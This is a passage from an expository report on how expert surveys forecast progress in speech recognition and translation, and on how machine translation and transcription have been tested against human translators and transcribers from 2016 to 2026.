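Matching a transcriber's accuracy depends only on capability. "Automatic and pervasive" captioning also depends on whether broadcasters install it, and the use of automatic court transcripts depends on whether courts accept them. Respondents to the later ESPAI were instructed to ignore such decisions, but ASRU respondents were not.

Forecasts can move later because a better alternative to speech has appeared, even if speech recognition has not stalled. The median date for airline booking by voice went from 2007 to 2010, 2022 and then 2032, and the share of "never" answers rose from 5% in 1997 to 41% in 2015. Respondents explained that websites had turned out to be a better way to book a flight. The same thing seems to have happened with voice search on mobile phones, where the median moved from 2025 to 2042 between the last two surveys, even as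 respondents became more confident about transcription and translation.

In the 1997 discussion, many attendees firmly believed that dictation would come with most PCs, but they were unsure how many people would choose to use it. In 2015, respondents often remarked that people might prefer other interfaces for performance or privacy reasons. One added that many users aren't good at putting their thoughts into clear spoken sentences, which better recognition won't fix.

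Adoption can also come before human-level accuracy. Respondents in 2003 expected automatic captioning by 2012 and automatic transcription of public proceedings by 2020, but they didn't expect machines to match the average transcriber until 2030. This order is plausible because captions with some mistakes may be better than none.

The statement about translating telephones is the hardest to interpret. Kurzweil had predicted that they would be in common use, but the survey's statement was only that they "allow two people across the globe to speak to each other". Microsoft's Skype Translator literally met that description for some languages when it went live in December 2014, yet the median answer a year later was 2035. Most respondents must have added their own condition about quality, the range of languages or the number of users, but the results don't show which.

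### Who answered

Fewer than half of attendees returned a form in 1997 and 2003. Only 61 people responded in 2015, despite record attendance at the workshop and promotion on social media, and only 21 responded in 2021. Respondents chose to take part, and the group differed each time, so a median may shift because different people answered.

The 2009 survey found no correlation between how optimistic respondents were and how long they had worked in the field. If that held in other years, having more students or more veterans at a workshop would not by itself have produced earlier or later dates. The finding also counts against the idea that researchers become more cautious with experience.

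The size of the 2021 sample is a bigger problem. Even if the 21 respondents had been a random sample of speech researchers, the true median for the field could plausibly have been anywhere between their sixth-earliest and sixth-latest answers. Even if none of them had answered "never", up to about 13% of the field could have held that view. On the transcriber statement, the fall from 19% in 2009 is too large to be due to chance alone, but the fall from 4% in 2015 could be.

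The 2021 respondents also seem simply to have been less willing to answer "never". One of the original statements, hardly a serious forecast, was that so many people will go hoarse from talking to computers that they will buy keyboards as an alternative. In 2015, 76% said this would never happen, but in 2021 only 10% (two people) did. Nothing in six years of speech research made this so much more likely. The share who said that the need for speech research would never end also fell, from 58% to 14%.

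Moore and Marxer think people answered carefully in 2021 because a high proportion gave their names. That may be so, but signing an answer could also discourage people from writing "never", which is easy to mock later. The 2021 figures are therefore weak evidence of how optimistic the field had become. The change of direction is better supported, because it had already appeared in the 2015 survey, which had three times as many respondents.

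### What the public expected

Moore, Li and Liao (2016), in *Progress and Prospects for Spoken Language Technology*, gave members of the public a modified version of the ASRU survey to compare their views with those of experts. They also ran a second survey on how people used speech technology. The public was more optimistic than the experts about what the technology might offer. But most users still preferred typing to talking, and they gave accuracy, privacy and online accessibility as the main obstacles.

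Other figures from the period also show little regular use. *Is Spoken Language All-or-Nothing?* (Moore, 2016) cites a survey from Liao's master's thesis in which 13% of respondents used an assistant such as Siri every day and 46% had tried one once and given up. *A Survey Investigating Usage of Virtual Personal Assistants* (2018) covered 118 people who had used an assistant at least once, most of them under 35. Of these, 55% used theirs less than once a week.

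The public expected more from the technology than the researchers did, even though many people had tried it and stopped using it. The public may have judged it by quick requests to a phone in a quiet room, while the researchers may have been thinking of overlapping voices and background noise, two of the obstacles mentioned in the 2015 survey. The two groups' questions were not identical, so the direction of the difference is more reliable than its size.

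## Surveys of machine learning researchers, 2016 to 2023

Respondents to the ASRU surveys worked on speech. The ESPAI went to a broader group of researchers who had recently published at a leading machine learning conference. Its organisers assigned the questions at random, so a specialist in image recognition might have to estimate when machines would translate Czech.

### Four surveys

In May and June 2016, Grace and colleagues contacted 1,634 researchers who had published in 2015 at NIPS (now NeurIPS) or ICML, two major machine learning conferences, and 352 responded. They offered a reward and did not mention the subject in the invitation, because researchers with strong views might otherwise have been more likely to reply. The survey covered 32 tasks, but each person saw only a few, so it took about 12 minutes.

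*Forecasting AI Progress* (Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues, 2022) reports a similar survey from autumn 2019. A technical error left out some questions, so some respondents did not get a corrected version until March 2020. The team also wrote again to all 352 people from the 2016 survey. Only 84 people replied, and the team could match 49 of them to their earlier answers.

AI Impacts repeated the 2016 survey in 2022 and 2023. AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022) reports that the organisers contacted a random half of the eligible authors, because the other half were assigned to another survey. In 2023 they expanded the survey to five conferences and a journal. AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) describes a pilot in which they offered $50 to one group and nothing to another. The paid group responded at a much higher rate, so they then offered payment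 to everyone.

| | 2016 | 2019 | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who was eligible | NIPS and ICML authors | NeurIPS and ICML authors | Half of NeurIPS and ICML authors | Authors at six venues |
| Contacted | 1,634 | 2,652 | About 4,271 | 18,459 |
| Responses | 352 (21%) | 524 (20%) | 738 (17%) | 2,778 (15%) |
| Tasks in the survey | 32 | 22 | 32 | 39 |
| Forecasts per task | 24 to 52 | 36.5 on average | About 90 | About 250 |

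The figure of 90 for 2022 is an estimate that assumes four tasks per person, as in 2023. In 2019, Zhang and colleagues could use forecasts from only 296 of the 524 respondents, mostly because the others had skipped the forecasting questions.

The 2023 survey added four venues, which could have changed the results even if no researcher's views had changed. Grace and colleagues therefore compared authors from the original two conferences with the other respondents. On the language tasks discussed here, the two groups' dates for a 50% chance differed by at most 0.6 years, and on transcription by about two weeks.

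According to Adamczewski's *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (2024), the ESPAI had rounds in 2016, 2022 and 2023, and AI Impacts plans to use his code for future rounds.

### The language questions

Eight of the 32 tasks in the 2016 survey involved translating, transcribing, answering questions or writing an essay. The last column is 2016 plus the pooled number of years.

| Task | What the machine must match | Forecasts | Years to a 50% chance | Date |
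|---|---|---|---|---|
| Translate most types of text in most popular languages | A fluent bilingual who is unskilled at translation | 42 | 8 | 2024 |
| Transcribe speech with varied accents in a noisy place | A typical human | 33 | 7.8 | 2024 |
| Translate a newly discovered language into English, using one document that exists in both | A team of human experts | 35 | 16.6 | 2033 |
| Translate speech in a new language, learning it from subtitled films | No human standard | 38 | 10 | 2026 |
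| Answer easily searchable factoid questions | An expert on the topic with internet access (the machine must do better) | 46 | 7.2 | 2023 |
| Answer easily searchable but open-ended questions, such as when home insurance covers a new roof | An expert on the topic with internet access (the machine must do better) | 38 | 9.8 | 2026 |
| Answer factual questions that have no definite answer, such as whether chiropractors are safe | No human standard, only "good answers" | 47 | 10 | 2026 |
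| Write a high-school history essay | High grades, and it must pass plagiarism detectors | 42 | 9.6 | 2026 |

Seven of the eight dates fall within four years of each other, and each is based on fewer than 50 people's answers, so the order of those seven means little. The published timeline doesn't help in judging the order, because its bars show how unsure the respondents were about each date, not how much the date might change if different people had answered.

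The newly discovered language is the exception, at almost 17 years, and it also gives the machine hardly any data to learn from.

Respondents gave similar forecasts for two related tasks: 8.2 years for handling telephone banking as well as a human operator, and 9 years for reading a text aloud so well that an expert listener couldn't tell the recording from a voice actor's.

The wording of the translation question stayed the same in later rounds, but its labels changed. The charts for 2022 and 2023 compare the machine with a "fluent amateur", which corrects the "expert/professional" caption of 2016. In the appendix to the later paper, the task's short name describes translating "nearly as well" as an untrained bilingual, which is slightly easier than the "about as good" in the full question.

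The transcription date was six years earlier than the one speech researchers had given a few months before. The median ASRU respondent in 2015 expected machines to match the average human transcriber in 2030. Part of the gap probably comes from the ESPAI's easier comparator, a typical listener, and from its focus on what a leading lab could build. But the ESPAI question also included noise and varied accents, which should have made its date later. Machine learning researchers may have been more optimistic about speech recognition than speech researchers were, but the questions differ too much to tell.

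### From three answers to one date

The gamma curve that Grace and colleagues fit to each person's three points starts at 0% on the day of the survey and rises towards 100%. It has two adjustable numbers, one for its shape and one for how far it stretches over time. They then average the curves year by year. If F₁(t), F₂(t) and so on are the chances that n respondents give to the milestone arriving within t years, the pooled chance is

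F(t) = (F₁(t) + F₂(t) + … + Fₙ(t)) / n

and the pooled date is the year in which F(t) reaches 50%.

Suppose there are only two respondents. Priya gets the fixed-probabilities framing and answers 2, 5 and 10 years. Daniel gets the fixed-years framing and answers 30% within 10 years, 50% within 20 and 80% within 50. Gamma curves fit both sets of answers closely, and they give these chances:

| Years from the survey | Priya | Daniel | Average |
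|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 50% | 18% | 34% |
| 7.5 | 76% | 24% | 50% |
| 10 | 90% | 31% | 60% |
| 20 | Almost 100% | 50% | 75% |

The pooled date is about seven and a half years away, earlier than the 12.5-year midpoint between Priya's 50% date of 5 years and Daniel's of 20. It is much closer to Priya's because she is nearly certain that the milestone will come soon, while Daniel spreads his probability over decades, including the early years.

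The 2016 survey gives both seven and eight years for translation because the answers were summarized in two ways. Seven is the median answer in the fixed-probabilities framing, and eight comes from averaging the curves from both framings.

For transcription, by contrast, some summaries give a longer time than the paper, ten years instead of 7.8. The same two methods could produce that gap if some respondents were confident of an early date, as Priya is. Which task comes first also depends on the method. The middle answers would put translation three years before transcription, while the pooled dates put transcription slightly earlier.

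Zhang and colleagues pooled their forecasts differently. They drew one curve using the median of everyone's shape numbers and the median of everyone's stretch numbers. They chose this method because of evidence that it gives more accurate forecasts and because extreme answers affect it less. But it can give strange results for small groups. For Priya and Daniel, it gives a date about 29 years away, later than either of them expects, because Priya's curve has a high shape number, Daniel's has a large stretch, and the combined curve uses the midpoint of their shape numbers and the midpoint of their stretch numbers.

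The two methods can also give very different dates when applied to real answers. One task in the 2016 survey was to beat professional game testers at all Atari games. Grace and colleagues calculated 8.8 years, or about 2025, from the answers of 38 people. Zhang and colleagues reanalysed the 2016 data with their own method and got late 2033. The two dates for winning the World Series of Poker were about a year and a half apart. A difference of a year or two between published forecasts may therefore be due entirely to the method of calculation, rather than to what researchers believed.

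The fitted curves also distort the answers somewhat. A curve with two adjustable numbers can always pass through two points, but usually not through three. Adamczewski found that when the fit is poor, the curve tends to match two of the points and miss the third. One respondent gave a 90% chance within 150 years, but the fitted curve gave 99.98%. Respondents never see these curves, so they can't correct them. When Adamczewski switched to curves that pass through all three points, the pooled results hardly changed. Replacing the average with the median changed them more, and he is very unsure which of those is better.

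In 2023 the organisers discarded about 8% of the answers to timing questions before pooling the rest, mostly because the answers were incomplete or gave a later year a lower chance than an earlier one. They kept answers of "never" and entered them as 100 million years, so these answers add nothing to the average chance at any date that matters. If a fifth of respondents answered "never", the pooled chance would reach 50% only when the others averaged 62.5%.

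### A different question in 2019

The 2016 respondents had estimated when a leading lab could complete a task if it chose to. Zhang and colleagues asked instead when somebody would have completed the task and made the result public, because that is easier to check. This condition is harder to meet, since somebody must also choose to do the work.

Because of the change, an earlier date in the 2019 survey must mean that researchers had become more optimistic, apart from chance differences between the samples, but a later date may mean only that they allowed time for a lab to do the work and publish it.

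The 2019 dates were earlier for 13 of the 18 tasks that Zhang and colleagues compared. The largest changes they mention were for matching the best students in the Putnam mathematics competition, which came forward by 29 years, and for writing a fiction bestseller, which came forward by 25. Whether the differences were statistically significant depended on the test. They single out no changes in translation or speech, although they suggest that the new date for fiction may reflect progress in language models.

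Answers from people who took both surveys are in principle better evidence, since a change in them can't come from a change in who responded. But only 41 of these people gave usable forecasts for individual tasks. At three tasks each, that makes about 123 forecasts, or roughly four for each of the 32 tasks from 2016, which is too few to show whether opinion about translation had shifted.

### How the dates moved by 2023

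The papers on the 2022 and 2023 rounds chart the pooled date for each task but give the number only for the six tasks expected to take longest, none of which involves translation, speech or answering questions. Other published results narrow down the dates for the language tasks.

Grace and colleagues report that the 2023 respondents saw at least a 50% chance that AI could fine-tune a language model without human help by 2028. Their chart lists tasks by date, earliest first, and seven of the eight language tasks come before that one, so the pooled dates for those seven were 2028 or earlier. The eighth, which involves a newly discovered language, comes later but was still within ten years.

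Comparison with the 2016 survey also gives a lower limit for the language tasks' 2023 dates. Grace and colleagues compared 18 tasks across the two surveys, presumably the 18 on the 2016 timeline, which include translation, transcription and the essay. Only three had moved earlier, each by more than a decade: writing a bestseller, winning the Putnam competition and proving publishable theorems. The others had therefore moved later. The essay's date in 2016 was about 2026, so its date in 2023 must have been later than that. Because the essay had the second-earliest date of all 39 tasks in 2023, the other language tasks must have been later still.

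Together these limits put the 2023 forecast for amateur-level translation between about 2026 and 2028, compared with 2024 in the original survey. The same range applies to transcription. Both forecast dates moved two to four years later over seven years, so the expected wait shrank from about eight years to between two and five. In the ASRU surveys from 1997 to 2009, by contrast, the median date moved later by more years than had passed.

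But the dates didn't move steadily in one direction. Between 2022 and 2023, pooled dates moved earlier for 21 of the 32 repeated tasks and later for 11, and the average change was one year earlier. Grace and colleagues plotted the tasks in order of how much their dates changed, and that order implies that seven of the eight language tasks moved earlier, while the essay task probably moved slightly later. So for translation and transcription, the 2022 dates must have been later than those of both 2016 and 2023.

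Grace and colleagues also tested whether the changes between 2022 and 2023 were larger than chance would explain. They used only the fixed-probabilities answers and left out the most extreme ones. The table shows how much the wait for a 50% chance shortened.

| Task | Place among the 39 tasks in 2023 (earliest first) | Reduction in the wait since 2022, in years | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
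| History essay | 2 | 1.2 | −0.2 to 2.7 |
| Factoid questions | 4 | 1.6 | −1.1 to 4.3 |
| Transcription | 7 | 2.7 | 1.1 to 4.4 |
| Open-ended questions | 8 | 2.3 | 0.2 to 4.3 |
| Translation (amateur level) | 9 | 2.7 | −2.3 to 7.6 |
| Questions with no definite answer | 12 | 5.0 | 1.1 to 8.9 |
| Speech translation from subtitled films | 16 | 2.7 | 0.8 to 4.6 |
| Newly discovered language | 27 | 2.5 | −0.7 to 5.7 |

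These figures appear to compare the number of years respondents entered, not calendar dates. If so, the 14 months between the surveys account for about 1.2 years of each reduction. That is the whole change in the essay forecast, which fits its position on the chart. It leaves a reduction of about a year and a half in the transcription forecast.

Four of the eight reductions were statistically significant on their own: transcription, open-ended questions, questions with no definite answer and subtitled films. But with eight tests, one could easily pass by luck, so a stricter threshold is sensible. After the usual correction, which divides the 5% threshold by eight, none of the four is significant, although subtitled films comes very close. The translation result is the least certain, with an interval almost ten years wide, so the survey can't show whether this group had become more optimistic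 about translation.

The language forecasts also changed far less than the forecast for AI in general. Over the same 14 months, the date by which respondents gave a 50% chance of machines outperforming humans at every task moved 13 years earlier, from 2060 to 2047. Respondents already expected language tasks to be among the first that machines would master, so those dates could not move much earlier.

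In October 2023, almost a year after the release of ChatGPT, respondents' pooled forecast was that machines would be able to write a good high-school essay in 2026 or later. A large minority may still have believed that machines could already do so. Grace and colleagues had kept every task from the 2016 survey, including any that they themselves thought machines could already do. Respondents who thought a task was already possible could enter a wait of zero or close to it, but the fitted curves all start on the day of the survey, so the pooled date can never be in the past. If 40% of respondents thought that machines could already write such an essay, the pooled chance would not reach 50% until the date by which the other 60% gave it an average chance of about 17%. That date could be years away if they were sceptical.

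## Tests of machine translation against human translators

### Microsoft's Chinese-English test

In March 2018 a Microsoft team claimed in *Achieving Human Parity on Automatic Chinese to English News Translation* that its latest system had matched professional translators. The test used about 2,000 sentences from the 2017 WMT contest, for which Microsoft commissioned new professional translations. Bilingual crowd workers compared the human and machine versions with the Chinese original, one sentence at a time, and scored them from 0 to 100. Both versions averaged about 69. The difference was not statistically significant, so the team counted the result as human parity.

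The same paper compared the system's translations with crowdsourced ones by non-professionals, and the system's were significantly better. This finding got less attention, but it is closer to the 2016 survey's question about amateur-level translation.

### Context, raters and the original language

Two groups retested the claim within months. Läubli, Sennrich and Volk had professional translators compare a human and a machine version of the same Chinese text and choose the better one, sometimes for single sentences and sometimes for whole documents. The table gives their preferences, from *Has Machine Translation Achieved Human Parity?*

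| | Preferred the human | No preference | Preferred the machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, single sentences | 41% | 9% | 50% |
| Accuracy, whole documents | 52% | 11% | 37% |
| Fluency, single sentences | 51% | 17% | 32% |
| Fluency, whole documents | 50% | 29% | 22% |

The professionals rated the machine more accurate on single sentences, by a margin small enough to be chance, but rated the human translations significantly more accurate on whole documents. Context can't fully explain why their judgments differed from those of Microsoft's crowd workers. The professionals found the human version more fluent even when they saw a single sentence, while the crowd workers' overall scores had shown no such difference.

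Toral, Castilho, Hu and Way (2018), in *Attaining the Unattainable?*, found that the test sentences were a problem because about half of the "Chinese" ones had first been written in English. WMT had paid translators to put them into Chinese so that it could use the same set in both directions. Translated text tends to be simpler and more literal than original writing, which makes it easier to translate back. On the sentences first written in Chinese, human translation did better than machine translation. The study also found that professional translators agreed with each other more than non-experts did, and were better at telling the quality of human and machine translations apart.

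Members of both groups later worked together on *A Set of Recommendations for Assessing Human-Machine Parity in Language Translation*, which reports that the professionals' translations contained significantly fewer errors than Microsoft's. So the 2018 system fell short of professionals, but these retests did not overturn the separate finding that it outperformed non-professionals.

### From 2018 to 2024

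Machines also appeared to match or beat human translators at the 2019 WMT contest when translating from English to German, English to Russian and German to English. *Reassessing Claims of Human Parity and Super-Human Performance in Machine Translation* (2020) describes an evaluation with more context, more proficient raters and no reference translation to bias them. The new evaluation supported only the claim of parity from English to German. Even that claim is doubtful, because when Freitag and colleagues had professionals mark errors in English-German translations from the 2020 contest, every human version scored better than every machine version.

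The result for Czech is better supported. In *Transforming Machine Translation*, Popel and colleagues (2020) compared a system from Charles University in Prague with a professional agency at translating English news into Czech. Raters, who saw the surrounding text, judged the machine significantly better at preserving the meaning but found the agency's translations more fluent.

A similar split appears in a much more careful test. In *Refined Assessment for Translation Evaluation*, Popov, Negodin and colleagues (2026) took eight English-Russian translations from the 2024 WMT contest, one by a human and seven by the top systems. They hired 13 professional translators with relevant degrees to rate them without time pressure. The translators spent a median of 6.3 minutes on each segment, compared with 34 seconds for WMT's raters, and found about seven times as many errors.

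The extra care made the differences between translations much clearer. The original WMT scores for the same sample could not separate seven of the eight. The professionals gave the human translation and the best machine translation, from the dubbing company Dubformer, the same combined score for accuracy and fluency, 83.9 out of 100. Counting errors gave a different order, with Dubformer at 8.2 weighted error points per segment, Claude 3.5 at 9.3 and the human at 9.4. Popov and colleagues conclude that the best systems may have overtaken the human translator in accuracy while still writing less fluent Russian.

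When professionals replaced WMT's raters, the human translation rose from third place to first in overall score but fell from first to third by weighted errors. Much of the change came from the raters rather than the procedure. A separate group of evaluators with good English but no required translation experience followed WMT's own method and found five times as many errors as WMT's raters had.

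### The 2025 contest

WMT groups translations into clusters separated by statistically significant differences in score. *Findings of the WMT24 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, Avramidis and colleagues, 2024) placed the human translation in the top cluster for seven of 11 language pairs. A year later, the human translation reached the top cluster for six of 15 pairs, though the languages and texts had changed.

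The 2025 contest avoided two of the faults in Microsoft's test. All the source texts were originally written in the source language, and raters saw each passage within its document. Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues (2025) also explain in *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task* that they used software to pick harder news articles, social media threads and video transcripts, because systems had become too good for ordinary test sets.

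The table compares the human translation with the highest-scoring machine translation for each language pair. Scores run from 0 to 100, except for English-Korean and Japanese-Chinese, where they are negative error points and a score closer to zero is better.

| Language pair | Raters | Human | Best machine | Ahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English-Chinese | Professional translators or linguists | 82.1 | 88.4 | Machine |
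| English-Japanese | Professional translators or linguists | 89.2 | 85.8 | Human |
| English-Estonian | Professional translators | 83.1 | 78.8 | Human |
| English-Icelandic | Professional translators | 87.5 | 77.6 | Human |
| English-Korean | Professional translators | −1.9 | −2.5 | Neither |
| Japanese-Chinese | Professional translators | −3.5 | −4.4 | Human |
| Czech-German | University linguists, researchers and students | 82.8 | 90.7 | Machine |
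| Czech-Ukrainian | University linguists, researchers and students | 90.1 | 92.9 | Machine |
| English-Czech | University linguists, researchers and students | 84.5 | 88.7 | Machine |
| English-Russian | Paid crowd workers | 70.5 | 83.4 | Machine |
| English-Serbian | Paid crowd workers | 88.7 | 94.2 | Machine |
| English-Ukrainian | Paid crowd workers | 87.3 | 90.3 | Machine |
| English-Bhojpuri | Paid crowd workers | 92.6 | 94.9 | Machine |
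| English-Maasai | Paid crowd workers | 9.6 | 9.8 | Machine |
| English-Egyptian Arabic | Paid crowd workers | 78.5 | 77.0 | Human |

Machines beat human translators in nine pairs, lost in five and tied in Korean. The results varied with who did the rating. Machines won one of the six pairs rated by professional translators or linguists, and eight of the other nine.

This seems to repeat the lesson of 2018, but the raters also judged different languages, and machines may be worse at Japanese and Icelandic than at Ukrainian. In the English-Russian test, where the language stayed the same, skilled raters did not consistently favour the human. Some of the 2025 verdicts also depend on very few people. Czech-German and English-Czech each had only one annotator.

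### How good the human translations were

Different sponsors paid different professional agencies to produce the human translations for WMT, so quality varied. Kocmi and colleagues point out that these translations can contain errors and aren't necessarily checked as thoroughly as a sworn translation or a published novel. The English-Russian human translation ranked tenth out of 19. The best machine scored 13 points higher, but weaknesses in the human translation could explain as much of that lead as the machine's quality does.

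A machine translation researcher with experience of human translation re-rated 40 of the English-Serbian documents. The official raters had left some non-existent words unmarked and had marked correct passages as errors. Some had also penalised whole translations for using the Latin alphabet, though their scores for this ranged from 10 to 90. In the new ratings, the human translation did better than its official sixth place and was roughly level with two of the systems that had beaten it. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro was still clearly ahead, producing seven of the 15 error-free translations, while the human translators produced three.

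The researcher also marked passages that departed from the English wording, kept the meaning and sounded completely natural. These made up about 4.2% of the words in the human translation and 3.5% in Gemini's. A middling system called GemTrans had the most, at 5.7%, along with many grammatical errors. This is one person's judgement of nine translations, but it suggests that machines can now produce natural phrasing too.

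Judging the contest by automatic scores would have given very different results. Shy-hunyuan-MT had the highest automatic score in every language pair except Bhojpuri, but human raters gave it only 3.2 out of 100 in Egyptian Arabic. Systems in that pair tended to write Modern Standard Arabic, the formal written language, instead of the Egyptian dialect, and the automatic metrics probably did not detect this.

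### The 2026 contest

The latest WMT contest offers fewer comparisons with human translators. WMT announced beforehand that many of the 23 language pairs would have no human translation, and it encouraged translators to edit machine output rather than translate from scratch.

The organisers released the human ratings in August and September 2026, and *In the Blind* analyses 16 of the language pairs. Six of them had human translations: Czech-German, Chinese-Japanese, and English into German, Estonian, Icelandic and Japanese. Human translation from scratch had the highest average score of all 44 entries. Machine output that people had edited came eighth if every segment counts equally and second if every document does. Counting documents equally gives much more weight to spoken recordings, because each recording is a single segment.

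Raters scored different entries on different segments, so these positions don't show that people beat machines on the same material. People and machines can be compared indirectly through an entry that software assembled by choosing among the outputs of seven models. People translating from scratch beat this entry by 5.7 points on the segments they shared. Six of the strongest machine systems, including Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5, beat it by an average of about 5.3 points in the same six language pairs, when each pair is weighted by its number of segments. That puts the leading machines roughly level with human translators. If every document counts equally, the margins are about 11 points for people and 9 for machines.

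Human translators led the software-assembled entry by 14.3 points on spoken recordings, their largest advantage, and by 3.6 points on everything else. On text from computer programs, such as menus and messages, even this entry was statistically indistinguishable from human translation from scratch.

The 2026 translations also show that an automatic metric can disagree sharply with human raters about human work. The metric in *FACET at WMT 2026 Automated Translation Quality Evaluation Task* (2026) ranked edited machine output first or second in every language pair where it appeared. It gave translation from scratch, the raters' overall favourite, an average rank of 13.3. The paper suggests that the metric may score polished text higher than first drafts. Someone who relied on the metric would conclude that unaided human translators had fallen far behind.

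### Fiction

Fiction received the highest scores of any type of text in the 2025 contest. In every language except Maasai, the best system scored between 87 and 99 on an English story. This is surprising because style matters so much in fiction.

The result was partly due to the text, which was two chapters of an amateur story from the fan fiction site Archive of Our Own. The organisers had too few stories to select a difficult one. The rating method also contributed. Kocmi and colleagues acknowledge that raters who look for errors may give a high score to a translation that has no errors but loses the author's voice.

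Zhang, Zhao and Eger (2024), in *How Good Are LLMs for Literary Translation, Really?*, compared published human translations with the output of nine systems and tested how much the results depended on the evaluation method. When students marked and classified errors, they judged nearly 60% of the human translations to be no better than the machine ones. When evaluators instead picked the best and worst of several versions, they chose the human translation as best 80% to 100% of the time. The systems' translations were more literal and less varied than the human ones.

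In an earlier test, *Exploring Document-Level Literary Machine Translation* (Thai, Karpinska and colleagues, 2022) had literary translators choose between published translations and machine versions of the same paragraphs. The translators preferred the published version 84% of the time.

Published translations are a higher standard than WMT's because an editor has usually worked on them. Both studies used systems that are now at least two years old, so the results don't show how large the gap is today, only that a high score for error-free fiction isn't enough to establish parity with a literary translator.

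### Languages with less data

Systems vary much more in quality in languages with less text to learn from. In the 2025 contest, Claude 4 scored 1.7 points below the human translation into Ukrainian and almost 40 points below the one into Icelandic. Gemini scored 10 points below the human translation into Icelandic and 4 points below the one into Estonian.

Bhojpuri is an apparent exception. Tens of millions of people in India and Nepal speak it, but little written Bhojpuri is online. Gemini's translation still scored 2.3 points higher than the human one, and the four crowd workers who rated this pair agreed closely. The result needs confirmation from professional translators, whose ratings changed the result for Chinese.

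In Maasai, a language of Kenya and Tanzania, Gemini scored 9.8 and the human translator 9.6. The difference was technically significant but means very little, because scores this low describe unusable translations. A competent human translator should do far better, so either the human translation was very bad or the ratings were. The four raters barely agreed with each other (their correlation was 0.17), and many systems wrote Swahili instead of Maasai. Metrics that estimate quality without a reference translation would probably miss that mistake, since they usually don't check which language the output is in.

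### Learning a language from very little data

Two of the milestones in the 2016 survey involve a language that is almost entirely new to the machine. The closest test to the Rosetta stone milestone uses Kalamang, a language of Indonesian Papua with fewer than 200 speakers and almost no presence on the web. *A Benchmark for Learning to Translate a New Language from One Grammar Book* (Tanzer, Suzgun and colleagues, 2023) gave language models a linguist's grammar of Kalamang, a word list and a few hundred translated sentences. One of the researchers, who also did not know Kalamang, learned it from the same materials and took the same test.

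| | Kalamang to English | English to Kalamang |
|---|---|---|
| Best language model in 2023 | 44.7 | 45.8 |
| Human learner | 51.6 | 57.0 |

These are chrF scores, where higher is better. The human learner scored higher in both directions, but the gap soon narrowed. In 2024 Google reported that Gemini 1.5, which could take in the whole grammar at once, translated English into Kalamang about as well as the human learner. It did worse than the learner when translating into English, the direction the survey asked about.

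The test also gives the machine more help than the survey question does. The survey question provides only a single document in both languages, while a grammar book includes rules that a linguist has already worked out and written down in English. *Can LLMs Really Learn to Translate a Low-Resource Language from One Grammar Book?* (Aycock, Stap and colleagues, 2024) found that almost all of the benefit came from the book's example sentences and their translations rather than its explanations. The models were therefore using the book much as they would use a document in two languages.

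A larger obstacle is that the survey requires the machine to match a team of experts, but the Kalamang test compares it with one learner working alone. Several field linguists, given the same materials and enough time, would probably do better than the learner. A machine could therefore beat the learner in both directions without reaching the milestone.

The other low-data milestone is translating speech in a new language after learning it from subtitled films. The Kalamang translation test involves only text, so it doesn't cover this. No published test appears to match the survey's wording, and it would be hard to say what score would meet the milestone, because the question includes no human benchmark.

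### Which comparators machines have matched

**Machines matched untrained bilinguals in widely used languages by mid-2025 at the latest.** The only direct evidence is Microsoft's 2018 result for Chinese-English news. Nobody has compared machines with untrained bilinguals across many languages and types of text, as the survey question would require. The evidence for 2025 is indirect but strong. In that year's WMT contest, GPT-4.1 was tested on the three languages that the survey had named as hard. It beat the professional translation into Chinese, came within 1.5 points of it in Egyptian Arabic and was 3.7 points behind in Czech. Few untrained bilinguals could do as well. Machines probably reached this level earlier, at least for news, but the tests don't establish the year.

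Machines have matched professional translators in some languages since about 2024, but not in general as of December 2026. The English-Russian test is the best evidence for 2024, because its raters were skilled and took their time. In 2025 professionals still led in Icelandic, Estonian and Japanese. In the 2026 ratings, the best machines were roughly level with professionals across six language pairs. All of these results concern ordinary agency work on texts such as news, social media posts and software. The WMT contests discussed here did not include legal contracts or medical records, where a mistake can do the most harm. Nobody has made a sound comparison with professionals for most of the world's languages.

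No study described here compares machines with a team of experts, meaning a translator, a reviser and a subject specialist working together. The closest comparison is with published translations of fiction, which usually involve both a translator and an editor. These were still clearly better than machine translations in 2024. Nobody has yet measured how well a team of experts could translate a newly discovered language.

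## Tests of speech recognition and speech translation against people

### Microsoft's claim and IBM's reply

Microsoft's speech researchers claimed human parity in October 2016, more than a year before the company's translation team did. Xiong and colleagues compared their system with a commercial vendor's professional transcribers on two sets of recorded telephone calls. IBM then had other transcribers work more carefully on the same recordings. The table gives the word error rates from both companies' papers.

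| | Strangers discussing a set topic | Friends and relatives |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's system | 5.8% | 11.0% |
| Microsoft's vendor | 5.9% | 11.3% |
| IBM's system | 5.5% | 10.3% |
| IBM's three transcribers, first pass | 5.3% to 6.1% | 6.9% to 8.7% |
| IBM's three transcribers, after a senior colleague's check | 5.1% to 5.6% | 6.8% to 7.8% |

Microsoft's system beat the vendor by 0.1 percentage points on the calls between strangers, a margin of about 21 words in a set of about 21,400. *Comparing Human and Machine Errors in Conversational Speech Transcription*, a follow-up by two members of the Microsoft team, reports that the difference was not statistically significant.

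The system often wrote "uh-huh" when the speaker had said "uh". Xiong and colleagues estimate that these mistakes added about 0.2 points to its error rate, which is more than that margin. People rarely confuse the two sounds, because "uh-huh" invites the other person to go on, while "uh" shows that the speaker hasn't finished.

With a margin this small, the choice of transcriber decided the result. One of IBM's three transcribers had an error rate of 6.1% on the first pass, worse than Microsoft's system, and another had 5.1% after the check, better than the system. All three worked for the same company, which had selected them for the quality of their past work. IBM used the transcriber who scored best on this same test as its human standard, so its human error rate is probably slightly too low. On similar calls, transcribers disagreed with each other on 4.1% to 4.5% of words when they worked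 very carefully and on 9.6% when they worked quickly.

*English Conversational Telephone Speech Recognition by Humans and Machines* concludes that parity was attainable on the calls between strangers but "a distant dream" on those between friends and relatives. On the second set, even the weakest first pass by an IBM transcriber had fewer errors than IBM's or Microsoft's system, so the choice of transcriber doesn't change the result. Working conditions may matter, though, because Microsoft's vendor received short, separate snippets from one side of the call, as the machine did, while IBM's transcribers apparently heard whole conversations.

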